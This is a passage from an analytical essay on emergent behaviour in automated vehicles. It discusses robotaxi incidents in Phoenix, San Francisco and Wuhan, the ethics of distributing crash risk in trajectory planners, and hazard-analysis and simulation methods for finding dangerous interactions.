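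Tailgating is a particular problem for a car that brakes early. At 15 m/s, a driver who shortens the headway from 1.5 to 1.2 seconds is 4.5 metres closer and has 0.3 seconds less to react. If drivers trust a robotaxi to be cautious and follow it more closely, they are more likely to hit it the next time it brakes hard for a false alarm. Developers then have more reason to delay braking, as Uber did in Tempe.

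Other experiments found no adaptation. *In the driver's mind* (2024) reports that participants overtook in the same way whether the oncoming vehicle was automated or human-driven. Its review of earlier work suggests that results likely conflict because only some studies told participants how the automated car would behave. Drivers accepted shorter gaps when Soni's group and one other gave them this information. Three studies that did not give it found no significant difference. Drivers may therefore respond to what they believe about the car rather than to automation itself.

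That explanation is convincing for a short experiment, but it isn't very reassuring for developers, because residents of San Francisco or Phoenix can learn how robotaxis behave from years of daily contact. An experiment with newcomers will miss the effects of this learning, as will a simulation whose drivers never learn.

Changing the software is also risky because other drivers have learned what to expect from it. Suppose an update lowers the rate at which the robotaxi yields from 99% to 90%, the human level. Drivers who still expect the old behaviour keep pulling out in front of it, and the share of these attempts that end in a conflict rises from 1% to 10%. The new policy might be safe among people who had never encountered the old one. Waymo's move to a more assertive style could have caused a similar rise in conflicts, but nobody has published the near-miss counts from before and after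 the change that would show it.

Two cautious road users can also block each other. Suppose two robotaxis reach a four-way stop together, and each waits one second, starts to move, and stops again if the other is moving. Because they run the same software, they keep starting and stopping at the same time. Human drivers usually get out of this because one is quicker or waves the other through. Developers can get a similar effect by making each car wait a random time. If each car picks one of ten waiting times at random, they tie in one round out of ten, and three times in a row only once in a thousand.

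California Insider's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes a real standoff on a congested dead-end street in San Francisco in December 2025. Two empty Waymo cars touched at low speed while one or both were turning around. They stopped and blocked a third Waymo, and staff had to drive the vehicles away manually. Because the cars touched, it is doubtful that yielding too much caused the standoff. Stopping after a collision is normally sensible, but here it blocked another car from the same fleet.

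### One pickup, two collisions

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a backwards-facing pickup that sat at an angle across a turn lane and a traffic lane. Two Waymo cars hit the pickup, one after the other. Waymo (2024) said in a blog post that its software predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly because the pickup and the tow truck faced different directions. The software may have predicted that the pickup would move in the direction it was facing, but Waymo has not published that detail.

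Human drivers also misjudge strange scenes, but different drivers misjudge different ones. Suppose 100 drivers pass an oddly towed truck and each has an independent 1% chance of hitting it. On average, one will hit it, and more than five collisions would be very unlikely. Now suppose 100 copies of a program pass instead, and the program misjudges 1% of such trucks. The average is still one collision per truck, but all 100 copies hit one truck in every 100 and none hit the other 99. In practice, the copies won't behave quite so uniformly, because each approaches at a slightly different position and speed.

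Statistics that count collisions per mile don't distinguish between the two cases. The usual uncertainty calculations also assume that one collision doesn't change the probability of another. But after the first Waymo hit the pickup, a second Waymo behind it was surely much more likely to crash than the fleet's average record would suggest.

Shared software also makes repairs faster. A fix prompted by one crash can reach every vehicle in the fleet, whereas one human driver's crash does not improve other drivers. Waymo began releasing corrected software on 20 December, nine days after the collisions. In February 2024, after consulting NHTSA, it filed a recall covering up to 444 vehicles, according to KRTV's *Waymo issues recall after two self driving cars hit the same truck*.

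By the three-question test, the Phoenix collisions look like a functional insufficiency in prediction. The second car would presumably have hit the pickup even if the first had not been there, so its collision did not depend on interaction between the cars. Three robotaxis entered the same closure in November 2026, which raises the same question of whether the cars influenced each other or only shared a weakness.

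### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's cars affected one another during the power cut of 20 December 2025, when a substation fire left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

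In a January filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) gave the times. The mayor's text messages to the company's chief executive, described in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), fill in the rest:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals go dark. For several hours, Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them |
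| About 15:00 | Waymo starts bringing some cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 17:46 | The mayor writes that a Waymo is blocking a fire engine on its way to an active fire |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends the service and tries to park its cars or call them back |
| 20:24 | The chief executive writes that all the locations he reported are clear |

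Waymo has not explained why the trouble took five hours to begin. The sun set shortly before 17:00, and darkness may have made the junctions harder to judge, but this is a guess.

The average workload alone should not have overwhelmed the staff. Waymo said at a hearing in March that about 70 people were on duty at any time to help its whole fleet (CBS News, *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*). Even if all 7,000 crossings had produced a request, staff would have received about 11 a minute if the requests were spread evenly over the 11 hours from noon. Six people could have answered them if each request took half a minute.

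A team that is large enough to handle the average number of requests can still fall far behind when many arrive together. Suppose 300 cars send requests at almost the same moment, 40 workers are free, and each answer takes two minutes because the junction is dark and crowded. The last car waits about a quarter of an hour. These figures are only illustrative, because Waymo has published neither the number of requests nor the time each one took.

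The waiting cars then lengthen the queue of requests, because one that stops at a junction can trap others behind it, and some of those will need help too. If every stalled car causes *r* further requests on average, an original request leads to 1 + *r* + *r*² + … in total. For *r* below 1 this adds up to 1/(1 − *r*), so *r* = 0.5 doubles the number of requests. At 1 or above, the total keeps growing until something else changes, such as the operator taking cars off the road. A line of braking cars has a similar threshold, since the disturbance grows along the line if each car brakes harder than the one ahead.

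There is some evidence for this feedback. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, notes that some of the robotaxis in pictures from that evening were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first. Smith suspects that this is hard for an operator that handles each car separately, and that poor sorting of requests can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would.

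Between noon and 23:00, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, among 829 cars that spent time there. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and staff retrieved the others. The total overstates the effect of the dark signals because it includes cars that were stuck in traffic. CBS News reported 63 cars stopped in intersections. That is just under 4% of 1,593, so the figure may instead be the number of cars that staff retrieved, some of which had parked out of the way.

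Accounts of the cause also differ. CBS News says the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed. In its filing, Waymo attributes the problem to the volume of requests and does not mention a loss of contact, which is more consistent with cars that still received answers, but late. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

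The cars' software contributed to the problem, although Koopman is right that no car needed to be defective. Waymo admits that the confirmation rule dates from its early deployment, when it had far fewer cars, and that the rule had worked in smaller power cuts. A rule that delays one car by 20 seconds can be a sensible precaution for a small fleet. But the developers had in effect assumed that the cars would request confirmation at different times, and a power cut makes them all request it at once.

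The stoppage meets the three-question test more clearly than the crashes in Tempe and San Francisco. Waymo reports no component that failed to work as designed. It had specified the request for confirmation, but nothing suggests that it had foreseen and accepted the resulting gridlock. The gridlock also required an interaction, since a single car's request on an ordinary evening would have received a quick answer. Smith calls the conditions "unusual – but still foreseeable", which is a fair criticism of Waymo's planning but does not change the classification.

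Besides delaying passengers, the stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles. Waymo conceded at a commission meeting in January that this had happened in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company's later filing lists two cars that emergency workers had to move themselves.

Waymo now has an alarm for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals. Its staff can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. Both changes deal with power cuts, but another kind of event that makes many cars send requests at once could still fill the same queue.

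### Other fleets that stopped in 2026

San Francisco had another jam on 4 July, when more than 100,000 people came to watch the fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) describes a letter in which the mayor attributed much of the disruption to Waymo's cars and cited reports that the manual override, which lets police and firefighters move a car, had not worked as designed. Waymo gave no cause in its public statement. If the override did fail, that fault would explain why the cars were hard to clear, but not why they had stopped.

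The largest reported stoppage in China happened in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March. More than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped, some in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). A later Chinese commentary, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says that several drivers ran into the stationary cars and one passenger was stuck for nearly two hours.

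The commentary states that the cars lost their connection to Baidu's servers, which triggered a minimal risk manoeuvre of stopping on the spot. This is plausible, since one passenger said customer service had mentioned a network fault, but it is not an official finding. Baidu had still not published the cause by early September, when FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) described a partial return of the service in Wuhan's outer districts. The explanation also leaves a puzzle, because Baidu had more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, and the failure cannot have reached all of them unless most were parked that evening.

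If the commentary is right, the Wuhan event looked like the one in San Francisco but had a different cause. The failed component would have been a server or network, so the three-question test would classify the event as a fault, followed by a manoeuvre that somebody had specified. In San Francisco, the help system was running, but the cars' own requests overloaded it. Backup servers might have prevented the stoppage in Wuhan but would have done little about a queue for human workers.

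An onboard fallback could help in both cases. According to the same commentary, a mandatory Chinese safety standard, whose final draft was ready in June, would require an automated car to handle the situation with its onboard system when the connection is unstable or remote help fails. A car at a dark signal could, for example, wait a limited time and then either cross with care or pull over somewhere harmless. The developer would have to accept that the car will sometimes cross without the confirmation it was built to ask for, and test whether hundreds of cars pulling over at once would find enough harmless places to stop.

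## Who bears the risk when a collision cannot be avoided

A planner can determine who gets hurt in a crash even if it has no explicit rule for doing so. It scores the available paths and picks the one with the best score, which may endanger a cyclist when another path would have endangered the passenger. An expert group appointed by the European Commission accepts such results under certain conditions. Some critics want explicit rules instead, and others think such choices are too rare to matter.

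### How a cost decides who is endangered

Suppose the automated car comes round a bend on a damp road at 15 m/s and finds the broken-down van 18 metres ahead. To stop in time it must brake at 15²/(2 × 18) = 6.25 m/s², and the tyres may not grip well enough for that. A cyclist is riding in the next lane. The planner has two paths, with invented numbers:

- Path A steers around the van. It carries a 10% chance of hitting the cyclist, with a harm of 0.8 on a scale from 0 (unhurt) to 1 (the greatest possible harm).
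- Path B brakes in the lane. It carries a 30% chance of hitting the van, with a harm of 0.3 to the car's occupant.

If risk is probability times harm, path A, which endangers a cyclist, has a risk of 0.08, and path B, which endangers the car's occupants, has a risk of 0.09, so the planner takes path A. Nobody programmed it to value occupants above cyclists, and the calculation weights them equally. But if harm is the probability that a collision causes a serious injury, a thousand such scenes would injure about 80 cyclists on path A or 90 occupants on path B. Taking path A every time would prevent about ten injuries, but everyone injured would be a cyclist who never chose to ride in the car.

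Any of these small changes reverses the choice:

| Change | Cost of path A | Cost of path B | Planner takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.080 | 0.090 | A |
| Harm to the cyclist counts 15% more | 0.092 | 0.090 | B |
| Harm to the occupant counts 15% less | 0.080 | 0.077 | B |
| Prediction puts the chance of hitting the cyclist at 12% | 0.096 | 0.090 | B |
| Sharp steering costs 0.02 more than hard braking | 0.100 | 0.090 | B |

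Engineers may have set the steering penalty to keep passengers from feeling sick, but here it protects the cyclist. The prediction row is equally problematic, because probably no prediction module can reliably tell a 10% chance from a 12% one in a fraction of a second.

This choice is arguably unplanned emergent behaviour by the three-question test. Every component works as specified, and the choice results from a combination of weights and estimates that each look acceptable alone. It is less clear whether the developers foresaw and accepted the choice. If they knew only that the planner minimises total risk, they accepted a method without knowing whom it would endanger in scenes like this one.

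An end-to-end network may have no such weights to inspect, so engineers can find out whom it would endanger only by testing it.

### The European group's position

In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), the expert group defines a dilemma as a critical situation in which the car will inevitably harm someone and its behaviour determines whom. The van scene does not quite meet this definition, because either path may end without injury. The group concedes that it is hard to say when ordinary risk management becomes a dilemma, so it treats dilemmas as a limit case of managing risk.

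In Recommendation 5, the group therefore starts with ordinary traffic, asking researchers to compare each type of road user's share of the harm with its share of time on the road. If cyclists accounted for 4% of the hours and 12% of the deaths, for example, they would bear three times their share. Regulators could then require cars to slow down near cyclists or give them more space, as long as total harm to other road users does not rise. The group sees this as correcting an existing inequality and denies that this values cyclists' safety above that of others.

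Under Recommendation 6, regulators may let behaviour in dilemmas "organically emerge" from these principles. By default, the outcome is acceptable if the car complied with the principles throughout the sequence that led to the crash and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma. The second condition is hard to meet. At 12 m/s, the car in the example could have stopped before the van by braking at 4 m/s², which a damp road usually allows. A car that enters a blind bend at 15 m/s would probably fail the condition whichever path it then took.

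The group has good reasons for not prescribing outcomes. Nobody can list every dilemma, a car often cannot reliably predict the results of its options, and it may be legally and ethically impermissible to let a car actively select a particular person to hit. Considering the full sequence also encourages developers to make cars drive more slowly and brake earlier, which prevents more injuries than a better choice in the last second.

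The group proposes recording and reviewing the outcomes of dilemmas, updating the software accordingly and sharing data with safety agencies, but a bad pattern would be hard to detect this way. If a fleet had 20 such crashes in a year and 13 of them injured someone outside the car, chance could easily explain the imbalance. The group's Recommendation 1 is stricter and requires that no new model or update put any category of road user at greater risk than conventional driving does. Crash reviews cannot show that an update meets this standard before it is released.

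### Bans, explicit rules and doubts about the question

In its 2017 report, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving ruled out any distinction by personal features, such as age or sex, in unavoidable accidents. This ban protects people from being ranked, and developers can follow it by keeping these features out of the planner's inputs.

That may not be enough, because a planner that never receives a person's age can still treat children differently. For instance, if the prediction module forecasts children's movements with less certainty, the wider forecast changes the calculated chance of a collision on every path. An end-to-end network receives camera images that show children and wheelchairs, so developers cannot simply remove those features from its input.

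The ban is also hard to reconcile with the European group's advice, in which Bonnefon and colleagues suggest that cars may be more cautious around young children and wheelchair users. In principle the two are compatible, since the ban concerns unavoidable accidents and the caution comes earlier. But a planner that uses one cost function throughout will still give a child extra weight once a collision is unavoidable, and that is a distinction by age. Developers would have to remove the extra weight when the collision becomes unavoidable, a moment the group itself says is hard to identify.

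Others want the public to make the choice openly. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, discusses a book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, who argue that society has to decide whom self-driving cars should save, and that regulation "needs to talk to code". Their case is strong if the alternative is a set of weights that a few engineers chose for other reasons and never published. Those weights are also subject to commercial pressure. In surveys published in 2016, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found that people approve of cars that minimise casualties but would rather ride in one that protects its passengers.

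A law could set how harms are weighed without prescribing outcomes, which would address an objection the European group could raise, that no rulebook covers every scene. For example, it could require that harm to a cyclist count at least as much as harm to an occupant, and leave the choice of path to the planner. Behaviour would still emerge, but from a weight that citizens could read and dispute. On this reading, the two camps disagree less than they appear to.

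Hölzer argues that braking, not evasive steering, should be the default in crash scenarios. In the van scene, that means path B. This rule is easy to test, other road users can anticipate it, and the car doesn't need to know who is in the next lane. Applied without exception, though, it would make a car hit a pedestrian straight ahead even when the next lane is empty. A sensible version would let the car steer aside when it has good evidence that the space there is free. Even then, the rule determines who bears the risk, because hard braking endangers whoever is directly ahead or close behind.

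A different objection is that such dilemmas hardly ever occur. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), Nyholm and Smids argued in 2016 that driving is poorly described by the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about diverting a runaway tram from five people onto one. Outcomes on the road are uncertain, and risk builds continuously instead of arising from a sudden choice between two options. The 2026 paper adds that everyday design decisions about risk matter more than occasional dilemmas.

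In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that the European recommendations assume unavoidable crashes and do not fully address routine driving. This is only partly fair, since Recommendation 5 covers speed and distance around cyclists in ordinary driving. They do offer a good example, which they showed to 18 experts. A car approaches a cyclist riding at half its speed. The passenger has an important meeting and will be on time if the car keeps its speed. The opposite lane is empty, but a double yellow line forbids crossing. The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about crossing the line.

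The critics are right about strict dilemmas, but their argument makes the distribution of risk more important. The weights that determine what the car does in the van scene also determine how closely it passes cyclists every day. If a fleet overtakes cyclists ten million times a year without ever facing a dilemma, and passing closer raises the risk of serious injury from one to two in a million per pass, ten more cyclists are seriously injured each year.

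### Planners designed to share risk

Current research still builds on an early attempt to put such principles into software. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, which a journal published in 2023, describe a planner that generates many candidate paths and calculates a risk for each road user on each path. The risk to road user *i* on path *u* is the highest value that probability times harm reaches along the path:

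*R*ᵢ(*u*) = max over time of *p*ᵢ(*u*) × *H*ᵢ(*u*)

Harm depends mostly on Δ*v*, the effective collision speed for each party. For road user A colliding with B,

Δ*v*_A = *m*_B/(*m*_A + *m*_B) × √(*v*_A² + *v*_B² − 2*v*_A*v*_B cos α)

*H* = 1/(1 + e^(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*_area))

where *m* is mass, *v* speed, α the angle between the directions of travel and *c*_area a correction for the part of the vehicle hit. Suppose a 1,800 kg car travelling at 10 m/s runs into the back of a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle and is riding at 5 m/s. Δ*v* is 4.8 m/s for the cyclist and 0.2 m/s for the car, so nearly all the harm falls on the lighter party. The group estimated the coefficients from American crash data, separately for people inside vehicles and people without that protection, and used the probability of a serious injury as its scale. It deliberately left out age and sex.

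The planner then combines several principles. One minimises average risk, a second penalises differences in risk between road users, and a third, called maximin, penalises the worst possible harm, however unlikely. A fourth gives less weight to people who caused the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule. The planner allows paths above a maximum acceptable risk only if nothing better remains. In that case it ignores comfort and progress, so a steering penalty could no longer decide the outcome in the van scene.

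Applied to the van scene, the first three principles disagree:

| Principle | Path A | Path B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.040 | 0.045 | A |
| Difference in risk | 0.080 | 0.090 | A |
| Worst possible harm | 0.8 | 0.3 | B |

With equal weights the sums are 0.92 and 0.435, so the planner brakes and the occupant bears the risk. Maximin ignores probability, so the formula shrinks the maximin term by raising the harm to a power γ of at least 1. Once γ exceeds about 19, the planner steers towards the cyclist again, and few members of the public would guess that an exponent could decide who bears the risk.

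*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) criticised the planner soon after it was published. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), the critics objected that the planner takes some principles out of context and that these can directly oppose each other. The table supports the second objection. Geisslinger and colleagues did not claim to have settled the weights, which they thought society should choose.

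Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner, with equal weights, to a selfish one that minimised only its own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. Each drove 2,000 simulated scenarios. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner's own risk was similar to the selfish planner's, while pedestrians, cyclists and other third parties faced much lower risks. In the simulated accidents, however, the harm to third parties was about the same under both planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of accidents and partly to inaccuracies in the risk model. The ethical planner lowered the risks it calculated, but the experiment doesn't show that it protected people better. The other road users' movements were also fixed, so they could not react to the car.

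Tolksdorf and colleagues measure the distribution of risk more precisely. Their planner can minimise the car's own risk, the risk to others or the average of both. They ran 683 scenarios, changing only this setting and how certain other road users were about the car's next move. At a T-junction, the car turned left before an approaching car arrived when it minimised only its own risk, but waited when it minimised the average. Overall, averaging raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7% and cut the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3%. Minimising only the risk to others did worst in total, because it put the car in considerable danger without consistently reducing the risk to others by much.

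These risks are again the planner's own estimates, and the other road users do not react. Four-fifths of the scenarios come from one family of T-junctions, which dominates the averages. Still, the study shows that changing one setting can measurably shift risk between people while the car otherwise drives much as before.

Trained planners make the shift harder to trace. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained a planner by reinforcement learning on traffic recorded by Waymo, using the harm formula above as a separate cost. They write that this cost treats all road users equally. Their reward, however, deducts 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for leaving the road. Under these penalties alone, hitting another car scores better than leaving the road. The separate cost may well keep the planner from choosing the collision, but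 nobody can tell from the formulas whether it does so after training.

*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) tries to learn the preference from people instead. It adds a component trained on human judgements, with one version based on minimising casualties and another on Kant's principle that nobody may be used merely as a means. The evaluation covers 200 human-annotated collision scenarios. The method makes the intended ethics explicit, but the preference is encoded in another trained model, so developers still have to test what that model does in scenes nobody annotated.

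### An audit that swaps the road user

Hölzer warns that a system with fewer crashes overall may still shift danger from occupants to vulnerable road users. Testers can look for this pattern directly by running the same scene several times and changing only who is in it. For example, they can replace a cyclist beside a van with a moped rider who has the same position, speed and movements. If the car then leaves more room, the type of road user made the difference.

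The swap has to be physically plausible. A cyclist, a moped rider and someone on an electric scooter can all travel at 5 m/s, and an adult, a child and a wheelchair user can all cross a street at 1.4 m/s. Replacing a pedestrian with a lorry would change the obstacle's size and the free space around it, so a different path would prove little. The simulation should also start well before the danger arises, because Recommendation 6 covers the whole approach and the car's speed may already differ before the bend.

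Auditors should record the path, the chance of a collision and the impact speed as well as the risk, so that they can tell whether a difference in risk comes from how the system drives. If an automated car drives identically past a cyclist and a small car, the cyclist still faces more risk because a bicycle offers no protection, though Recommendation 5 may require the developer to compensate for this. If the automated car passes closer to one group or brakes later for it, that difference comes from the driving system.

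When a difference appears, a second set of runs can help to find its cause. In the first set, the whole system works from simulated sensor data. In the second, the planner receives the exact position and type of every road user. If the car passes wheelchair users too closely only in the first set, perception is probably detecting them late or misjudging their width. If it does so in both, the cause lies in prediction or planning. A network that accepts only camera images can't be tested this way, and auditors also have to check that it isn't reacting to a poorly simulated wheelchair.

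The number of scenes depends on how small a difference matters. For an 80% chance of detecting a true average difference *d* at the usual 5% significance level, the audit needs roughly

*n* = 7.85 × (*s*/*d*)²

pairs of runs, where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. With a typical risk of 0.08 and invented values for the spread, the numbers look like this:

| What the auditors compare | Pairs needed |
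|---|---|
| Risk in critical scenes, *d* = 0.008 and *s* = 0.05 | about 310 |
| The same, but with half the difference | about 1,200 |
| Risk in ordinary scenes, of which one in 20 is critical | more than 6,000 |
| Collisions, where 3% of scenes injure only the cyclist and 2% only the moped rider | about 3,900 |

Geisslinger and colleagues found that most risks in their 2,000 scenarios were close to zero, so auditors should concentrate on critical scenes. They should calculate risk as well as count crashes, because crash counts require far more runs. Comparing every pair of six road user types takes 15 comparisons, and using a stricter threshold to limit false alarms nearly doubles the number of runs needed. The scenes must also differ substantially, because 300 versions of one T-junction mostly provide information about that junction. If the planner's output varies from run to run, each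 version needs to be repeated, as the section on test results explains.

The audit must use a harm model independent of the planner's. If the planner underestimates injuries to cyclists, an audit with the same formula will repeat the mistake and make the distribution of risk look fair. Auditors need separate injury curves for pedestrians, cyclists, riders of powered two-wheelers and vehicle occupants, based on impact speed, mass and angle and checked against real injuries. The curves may reasonably include age, since older people suffer worse injuries at the same speed, but using age to measure harm is different from letting the car use it to choose a path. Curves based on police-reported crashes probably exaggerate harm at low speeds, because many minor collisions never enter the records. Auditors should therefore repeat the calculation with at least one other plausible model and treat any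 difference in risk between groups as unproven if it disappears.

Before the first run, developers should write down which differences they intend, such as an extra half metre for cyclists, so that an auditor can separate these from unplanned ones. Suppose the audit finds that the car passes wheelchair users 20 centimetres closer than adults on foot, and no document mentions it. The developers can then no longer claim that they didn't know, but they can correct the behaviour or defend it in public.

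## Finding dangerous interactions by hazard analysis and simulation

To find interactions that nobody has noticed yet, engineers analyse the design on paper, often before the car exists, and later use a computer to search simulated traffic for dangerous combinations. An audit that swaps a cyclist for a moped rider, by contrast, tests for a difference that somebody has already thought of. Paper analysis is inexpensive and can include remote staff and other drivers as well as software. Simulation can reveal a failure that nobody on the team expected, but only if the simulation includes its cause.

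### Working through one command

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed for systems that can have accidents even when no part is broken. A team first lists the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. It then draws the control loops, which show the commands each controller sends and the feedback it receives. In the braking loop, the planner sends a command, the brakes slow the car, the sensors measure the new situation, and the perception system updates the planner's model of the scene.

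The team then takes each command and asks four questions about it. For "brake", with the broken-down van ahead, the answers might look like this:

| When is the command dangerous? | At the van | A possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| It is absent | The car drives into the van | Prediction expects the van to move off |
| The planner gives it wrongly | The car brakes hard in free traffic and the driver behind hits it | Perception takes the van's shadow for a pedestrian |
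| It comes too early or too late | The car brakes but cannot stop in time | Three modules each wait a third of a second for confirmation |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The car releases the brake and rolls into the van | A passing cyclist hides the van for a moment and the software drops it |

The causes in the last column matter most for emergence. STPA examines the controller's picture of the scene, because a planner with a wrong or outdated picture can give a dangerous command even when every component works. In Tempe, the planner was working from a prediction that the woman would stay in the next lane. The team turns its answers into requirements, for example that the car may release the brake only with positive evidence that the lane ahead is empty, or that it must not block a live lane. Listing both together gives the team a chance to notice that they conflict before the car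 is on the road.

The question about stopping an action too soon fits the San Francisco crash of 2023 well. If the Cruise car did stop after the impact, it then released its brakes with a woman underneath. A team that had asked when it is dangerous to release the brake after a collision could well have found this case, although that is easy to say in hindsight.

STPA can establish that braking may come too late, but it gives no numbers, so finding the latest safe moment to brake requires a calculation or a simulation. The number of combinations of conditions also grows quickly. If ten conditions matter, such as the road surface, the visibility and the traffic behind, and each has three levels, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations for every question. Teams therefore write down only the combinations that seem relevant.

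The result also depends on how much of the system the analysts include in their diagram. During the San Francisco power cut, the control loop included a remote worker who confirmed that a car could cross a junction where the traffic lights were out. Analysts would surely ask what happens if that confirmation comes late, and for one car the answer is a short delay. They would find the gridlock only if the diagram included hundreds of cars sharing one team of remote workers.

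### Following small variations through an overtaking manoeuvre

Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, invented the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to analyse accidents that come from ordinary variation. The analyst lists the functions that have to be performed, such as observing oncoming traffic, and describes each one by its input, output, preconditions, required resources, controls and timing. The analyst then links each function to the others that its output affects, estimates how much each output normally varies, and traces where the variations could reinforce each other.

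Suppose a driver who wants to pass the van looks up half a second late, judges the gap from that look, and pulls out a little slowly. Each mistake is minor, but together the delays may use up the gap.

In the doctoral thesis *The Contribution of Automated Driving to Road Traffic Safety* (Technical University of Munich, 2024), Grabbe applied FRAM to overtaking on a road with oncoming traffic. The model contains 210 functions for four vehicles: the overtaking car, the car it passes, a car behind and an oncoming car. It divides the manoeuvre into five stages, from following to settling back into the lane. Grabbe compared an all-human version with four others: one with the overtaking car automated, one with the oncoming car automated, one with both automated, and one in which a human and the automation shared control of the overtaking car.

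A score adds up the variability of all functions and their links. This score was worst when both cars were automated and best with shared control. Passing was the most critical stage in all five versions.

The effect of automating one car depended on whether the other was automated. During passing, automating either car alone raised the score only slightly, but automating both raised it considerably. By contrast, while the overtaking car was still following, automating both cars gave a better score than automating the overtaking car alone. A team that analysed each car separately would miss both effects.

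The model can also help decide where to test. When the overtaking car was automated, the functions that stood out were observing oncoming traffic and assessing whether overtaking was safe, whereas with a human driver, keeping enough distance to the car ahead caused much more of the instability. Grabbe also warns about functions that rarely vary but affect much of the system when they do, because their good record can hide how much depends on them.

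These results come from a model rather than observed traffic. The thesis compares the scores without statistical tests and describes the shared-control version as theoretical, because real shared control would probably add functions that the model lacks. It also calls the model's behaviour plausible partly because the scores match expectations. Such a match is a reasonable check for mistakes in the model, but weak evidence that the model can reveal unexpected behaviour.

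STPA and FRAM can include only the functions and links that someone on the team imagines. For example, the analysis will omit a cyclist who swings out from behind the van if nobody thinks of one.

### How a simulation search works

Simulation can try combinations that nobody would think to write down. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation-based Validation for Autonomous Driving Systems*, divide the work among three programs. A generator sets up the traffic, a simulator runs it, and a monitor checks whether the cars broke any of the required properties, such as avoiding collisions or obeying traffic rules. In a search, the result of each run also influences the next one:

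1. The tester chooses the parameters that may vary and their ranges. At the van, these could be the car's speed, the grip of the road, the distance of an oncoming car, the moment a cyclist swings out and the reaction time of the driver behind.
2. The generator picks a value for each parameter, and the simulator runs the scene in closed loop.
3. A score measures how close the run came to failure, for example by the smallest gap between the car and anyone else.
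4. The search uses the scores so far to propose new values, and the cycle repeats.

The search is necessary because there are too many combinations to run them all. Five parameters with 20 values each give 3.2 million combinations. At 30 seconds per run, one computer working in real time would need about three years, and five more such parameters would multiply that time by 3.2 million. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021), a review of 86 papers, calls the number of possible driving scenarios virtually infinite.

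The score given to each simulated scenario largely determines what the search finds. If it only records whether there was a crash, the search has no guidance until it finds a crash by chance. A graded score provides guidance, but it can steer the search towards the wrong scenarios. For example, if the tester rewards dense traffic on the assumption that crowding is dangerous, the search may produce a traffic jam in which vehicles move too slowly to hurt anyone.

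### Choosing the next run

The common strategies differ in how they choose the next run, and they answer different questions:

| Strategy | How it chooses | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Draws values as often as they occur in traffic | How often the car fails |
| Evolutionary search | Combines and alters the most dangerous runs so far | Examples of failures |
| Adaptive stress testing | Looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure | The likeliest way to fail |
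| Importance sampling | Draws dangerous values more often than they occur, then corrects for it | How often the car fails, from fewer runs |

Random sampling is the simplest method and needs no score, but it is slow to find rare failures. If the car crashes in one of 100,000 encounters with a van, a tester needs about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. Estimating the crash rate to within about 20% takes roughly 100 crashes, and therefore ten million runs. For road testing, *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that demonstrating an automated vehicle's safety statistically would take more than 11 billion miles.

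Evolutionary search is particularly good at finding interactions. Suppose a cyclist swings out in one run and the car misses him by 60 centimetres, while in another the road is damp and the car stops 50 centimetres from the van. The search can combine the cyclist from the first run with the damp road from the second. The new run may end in a crash even though neither condition caused one alone. The search described earlier found conflicts between braking functions in a car from IEE this way. But the combination is only a promising guess, and because the search concentrates on dangerous runs, its results do not show how often the failure would happen in traffic.

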